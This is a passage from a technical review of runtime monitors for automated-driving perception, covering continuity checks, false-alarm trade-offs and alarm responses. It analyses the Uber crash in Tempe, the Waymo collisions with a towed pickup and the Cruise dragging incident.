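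Confidence scores do not distinguish detected boxes from predicted ones. In the accuracy tests, Taherin and colleagues gave each predicted box the score of the object's last detection, so a car that the detector has just lost can still have a score of 0.9. The tracker should therefore pass on, with each box, the number of frames since the detector last found the object. Albireo already keeps this count internally. A monitor can then check the tracker's output for jumps and class switches, and use the count to find objects the detector has lost.

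However, raising an alarm for every filled gap would produce too many alarms. At 5 frames per second, 49% of frames is about 8,800 per hour.

A check can also run inside the step that combines detections from several sensors. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) builds checks into this step for roadside sensors on a German motorway and at a city junction. At this step, the program still has each sensor's separate detections, so it can look for faults in an individual sensor. After the detections are merged, one sensor's detection may hide a gap in another's.

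### How long to wait before raising an alarm

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad frames in a row before the system raises an alarm, but this also delays real alarms. At 10 Hz, the third bad frame arrives 0.3 seconds after the last good one, and a vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 4.5 m in that time.

Whether 4.5 m matters depends on the distance to the obstacle. Braking at 9 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop. Suppose the obstacle is 12.5 m away in the last good frame, and the vehicle brakes fully at the moment of the alarm. If the first bad frame triggers the alarm, the vehicle has 11 m left and hits the obstacle at 5.2 m/s (19 km/h). If only the third bad frame triggers the alarm, the vehicle has 8 m left and hits the obstacle at 9 m/s (32 km/h).

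Checking ten objects at 10 frames per second means 360,000 checks per hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check produces 360 false alarms per hour, or one every ten seconds. Limiting them to one per hour requires a rate below 0.0003%. The benefit of waiting for a violation to persist before raising an alarm depends on how long false alarms last.

The table assumes that the check wrongly flags 1% of objects in each frame. It compares a case where false alarms are independent from frame to frame with one where a false alarm continues into the next frame half of the time. Consecutive flagged frames count as one alarm.

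| Bad frames required | Time since last good frame | Distance at 15 m/s | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, half continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 3,564 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 3.0 m | 36 | 900 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 4.5 m | 0.4 | 450 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | below 0.001 | 113 |

Waiting for three frames almost eliminates false alarms caused by random noise in the scores, but it helps much less with those caused by occlusion. The passing van described earlier, for example, hides a pedestrian for about three frames, which is long enough to trigger the three-frame rule. Better occlusion handling would remove this alarm without any delay.

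A developer can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer objects. In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues describe research that found a detector's errors are dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. If only one of the ten objects is in the vehicle's path, checking that one alone cuts the false alarms to a tenth. However, if the detector gets an object's position wrong, it can place an object that is in the path outside it, and the object then goes unchecked.

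Yatbaz and colleagues restrict TRIM, their monitor of a lidar detector's internal activations, in a similar way. It looks for missed objects up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. Its false-alarm rates are high:

| Share of frames with a missed object that TRIM flags | Share of other frames that it flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so at the 80% setting only about 22% of the alarms would be correct. In one comparison, Yatbaz and colleagues lengthened the window from two frames to eight, or from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds at their 2 Hz frame rate, and the probability that TRIM ranks a frame with a miss above one without rose only from 0.694 to 0.697. Most of the gain from using several frames came from adding the second.

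### Responding to an alarm

Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies of such monitors do not investigate what should happen after the monitor raises a flag. The possible responses differ mainly in the consequences of a false alarm.

**Logging.** The vehicle can store the flagged frames for labeling and later retraining. This doesn't help the vehicle at the time of the alarm, but a false alarm uses only storage and some of an annotator's time, so even a check with hundreds of false alarms per hour can be useful. The evidence for this response comes from the retraining experiments described earlier.

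Albireo's gain in average precision is the clearest evidence that automatic repair can help, but its trials with five and eight frames show how quickly repair becomes harmful. Taherin and colleagues do not guarantee that their system is safe.

When detections break its limits, CogSense adjusts the contrast of the image and runs the detector again, instead of correcting the detections directly. Across six video clips, false detections fell from 88 to 77 (12.5%). In one clip, they fell from 14 to 12, but the share of detections that were correct also fell, from 99.31% to 99.04%. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, correct detections in that clip dropped from about 2,000 to about 1,240. Kwon and colleagues do not report how often the limits correctly identified an error, so the results do not show how much the continuity checks contributed.

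A more cautious repair for a class switch is to report a broader class. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system unsure whether an object is a car or a truck could report a "vehicle". Doing this after a class switch avoids guessing which of the two labels was wrong. It helps only if the rest of the software can plan for a "vehicle", and a class broad enough to cover both a pedestrian and a car would give little guidance.

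**Slowing down.** Lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the detector more frames to find the object again. The vehicle needs 8 m to stop from 12 m/s, compared with 12.5 m from 15 m/s. A false alarm delays the vehicle by a few seconds, but a vehicle that slowed down 450 times an hour would be unusable and might surprise the drivers behind it. Ayerdi and colleagues list slowing down among the possible responses but did not test its effects; they tested how well MarMot predicts failures.

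*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) proposes connecting its monitor to a supervisor that checks the vehicle's planned movements. The response could then depend on the situation, and the vehicle would not need to brake for a doubtful object far from its planned path. The monitor combines lidar checks, which take 17 ms on average, with checks of each object's past movement, which take 12 ms. In simulation and on nuScenes data, it detected position errors larger than 0.7 m with precision and recall above 90%. It performed about as well on brief speed errors above 2 m/s, but detected permanent speed errors this reliably only above 6 m/s. The researchers estimate that a speed error of about 3 m/s is dangerous, so a dangerous permanent error could reach the supervisor without a warning.

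Ferreira and colleagues name handing control to a person and emergency braking as the usual last resorts for systems that depend on cameras, because a simple backup controller that does not need the same learned perception is hard to build. Handing over control can be hazardous when there is little time. If the driver needs two seconds to take over, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels another 30 m, more than twice its stopping distance. Emergency braking is faster but can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

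Testing these responses requires a system that reacts to the alarm, because a recording continues the same way whatever the monitor does. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulator studies that run the same scenario with and without a monitor to measure the accidents avoided and the driving time lost. The published tests of PerceMon, CogSense and the monitor of Chen and colleagues measure computing time, detections or alarms, but not whether a vehicle avoids more collisions. Lou and colleagues did measure collisions, but only in scenes with an attack, so their result doesn't include the effect of false alarms in ordinary traffic.

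## Accidents and recalls involving broken continuity

Crash investigations can show the consequences of wrong outputs on the road. The most detailed public record is of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a woman crossing the road before hitting her.

### The pedestrian's changing class in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was driving a Volvo SUV at about 72 km/h. The SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019, with a timeline taken from the system's data. In the timeline, the first class came from radar and all later ones from lidar, and "other" means an unknown object.

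| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
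| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software normally predicted an object's path by combining its earlier positions (its tracking history) with a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. As a result, the software treated the woman as stationary after most changes of class. When a class lasted a little longer, the software again had some history to use, but it combined this with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

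According to the NTSB, the system kept tracking the pedestrian until the crash. Judging by where it first detected her and by the widths of the lanes, she covered roughly 9 m in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. But ATG's rule treated her as a new object each time her classification changed, even though only the labels were wrong.

A stable class alone would not have saved the pedestrian. The system never classified her as one, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If it had classified her as a vehicle throughout, its output would have satisfied the stable-class relation, but it might have kept predicting that she would follow the left lane.

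### How much time an alarm would have left

The earliest point at which a stable-class check could have raised an alarm depends on what the developer counts as a change of class. The NTSB puts the SUV 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and the other distances below are calculated from the SUV's recorded speeds. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by up to 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Within these limits, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop.

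| What counts as a change | First alarm before impact | Distance to the point of impact | Distance to spare after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference, even between radar and lidar | 5.2 s | 100 m | 58 m |
| Any difference between lidar classes | 4.2 s | 80 m | 38 m |
| Loss of a known class | 3.8 s | 72 m | 30 m |
| Only a switch between two known classes | 2.6 s | 48 m | 6 m |

A check could not realistically have raised the alarm at 5.2 seconds before impact, because the software treated the lidar detection as a new object and the check would have had to link it to the radar detection on its own. At 4.2 seconds the software assigned a class to an unknown object, which is normal. This took one second, just within the limit that Hekmatnejad and colleagues set in their requirement 6. The first clear violation came at about 3.8 seconds, when the software changed a "vehicle" back to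 unknown. The SUV's own software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 21 m left.

The last column assumes that the alarm triggers the brakes at once, but an alarm alone would not have slowed the SUV. After the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second and did not alert the operator, because ATG worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. Class-change alarms would probably have caused the same worry, since the classes assigned to harmless objects also change.

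The alarm could instead have warned the operator. If she had reacted two seconds after a warning at 3.8 seconds before impact, the SUV would have had about 32 m left to stop. The local police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in 22 m. If she had taken three seconds to react, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 49 km/h instead of the actual 63 km/h. A warning at 2.6 seconds would have come too late to stop the SUV in time with either reaction time.

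The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB also criticises ATG's safety culture, its oversight of operators and its decision to remove the second operator from each car. It criticises Arizona for lacking a safety-focused approval process for such tests.

ATG had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although it began to brake only 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance, but they suggest that a late detection followed by hard braking could have been more useful than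 an early alarm without a response.

After the crash, ATG changed its software to keep using an object's earlier positions when the class changes, and it removed the one-second suppression. ATG ran the newer software on the sensor data from the crash and reported, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, that it classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the newer software classified her correctly, this run does not show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped on its own.

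### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, the continuous movement of a towed pickup led to two collisions. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

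Waymo recalled the software in February 2024. Its defect notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), says that the wheels on the towed pickup's rearmost axle were turned at a significant angle. This was presumably the front axle, since the pickup was facing backwards. A towed vehicle normally swings into line, but the turned wheels kept the pickup at an angle and to one side of the tow truck's path. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's wrong prediction to this "persistent orientation mismatch".

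Waymo does not state which movement the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck and leave the lane, or that the pickup would drive off in the direction it was pointing. Either prediction could explain why the cars did not avoid the pickup.

Neither of Waymo's documents mentions a missed detection or a change of class, and the pickup would have satisfied all three continuity relations because it stayed in view, moved steadily and remained a pickup. The limit on turning that Lou and colleagues propose would not have flagged it either, because the pickup's heading relative to the road hardly changed. A check that required vehicles to move in the direction they point would have flagged it in every frame, even though the detections were correct. Software that then changed the pickup's velocity to match its heading would have made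 the output worse.

A better check for this case would compare each predicted position with the position measured a moment later. If the software repeatedly predicted that the pickup would leave the lane, and the pickup stayed in it, the growing error would have indicated a wrong assumption about the pickup's motion. Waymo has published no positions or times for the two approaches, so it is impossible to calculate how early this check would have raised an alarm.

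Both cars had the same fault and met the same truck, so the two collisions are not independent evidence of how often this happens. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare. It updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the recall.

Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, recalled software for a related problem earlier that year. According to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), a third-party copy of NHTSA's summary, the software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated buses and lorries. A single box with a single heading describes these vehicles badly because their parts can point in different directions.

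### A lost track in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for an instant and then drove on for about 6 m, dragging her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the causes and filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

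Exponent found that the Cruise car had detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second of the first impact, the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It began to brake only 0.25 seconds before contact, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and was still moving at about 30 km/h when it hit her.

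A persistence check could therefore have raised an alarm at least 1.9 seconds before contact. Exponent calculated that the car could still have avoided her by starting to brake more than a second later, 0.78 seconds before contact. But during that second she was on the Nissan's bonnet and roof, in the next lane, and a check with an exception for occlusion would probably not have raised an alarm. The software's own predictions were better evidence of danger. They had shown the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian as consistent with a collision, but the software did not use them to anticipate that she might land in the car's lane. Exponent concludes that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first impact.

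The poor track also affected the car's response after contact, because the software chose that response using the last tracked position of the object it had hit. Just before contact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane but the map misplaced that lane's edge.

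Exponent rules out the intermittent classification as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, including unknown objects, so losing the label made no difference. In Tempe, objects classified as "other" had the least protection. The same kind of violation can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the rest of the software handles unknown objects.

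The car stopped because of a different consistency check. As it dragged the woman, its left rear wheel turned differently from the other three. When the accumulated difference grew large enough, 5.8 seconds after contact, the software switched to a degraded state that triggers an immediate stop. The check didn't need to identify the cause, because its response was safe whatever the cause was. But it took about four seconds to respond after the car started moving again.

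Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, cautions that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) is a separate safety analysis but relies on the same published documents, so it can't independently confirm what happened to the track.

### Why recall files cannot give a rate

Cruise's shorter descriptions of the crash omit Exponent's account of the lost track. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributes the dragging to the software wrongly characterising the collision as lateral, but does not mention the track that led to that error. Its field for the cause is blank, as in Waymo's filing on the pickup. Cruise's public summary of Exponent's findings mentions the accurate tracking before the Nissan's impact but not the intermittent tracking afterwards. A researcher who searched only recall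 notices for lost or reclassified objects would have missed this case.

Other recalls concern decisions that followed a successful detection. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that yielded to a stopped school bus and then drove on too early, because the software had determined that they might be in the bus's way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that a car may detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. As Waymo describes them, neither defect would violate a continuity relation.

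Even complete accident and recall files would not show how often detections break continuity, because they normally record a violation only after something has gone wrong. ATG's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A stable-class alarm would have been a valuable warning if classes rarely alternated on those trips, but mostly a nuisance if they often did so without consequences. To find out, ATG would have had to run the check on its recordings of uneventful trips and count the alarms.
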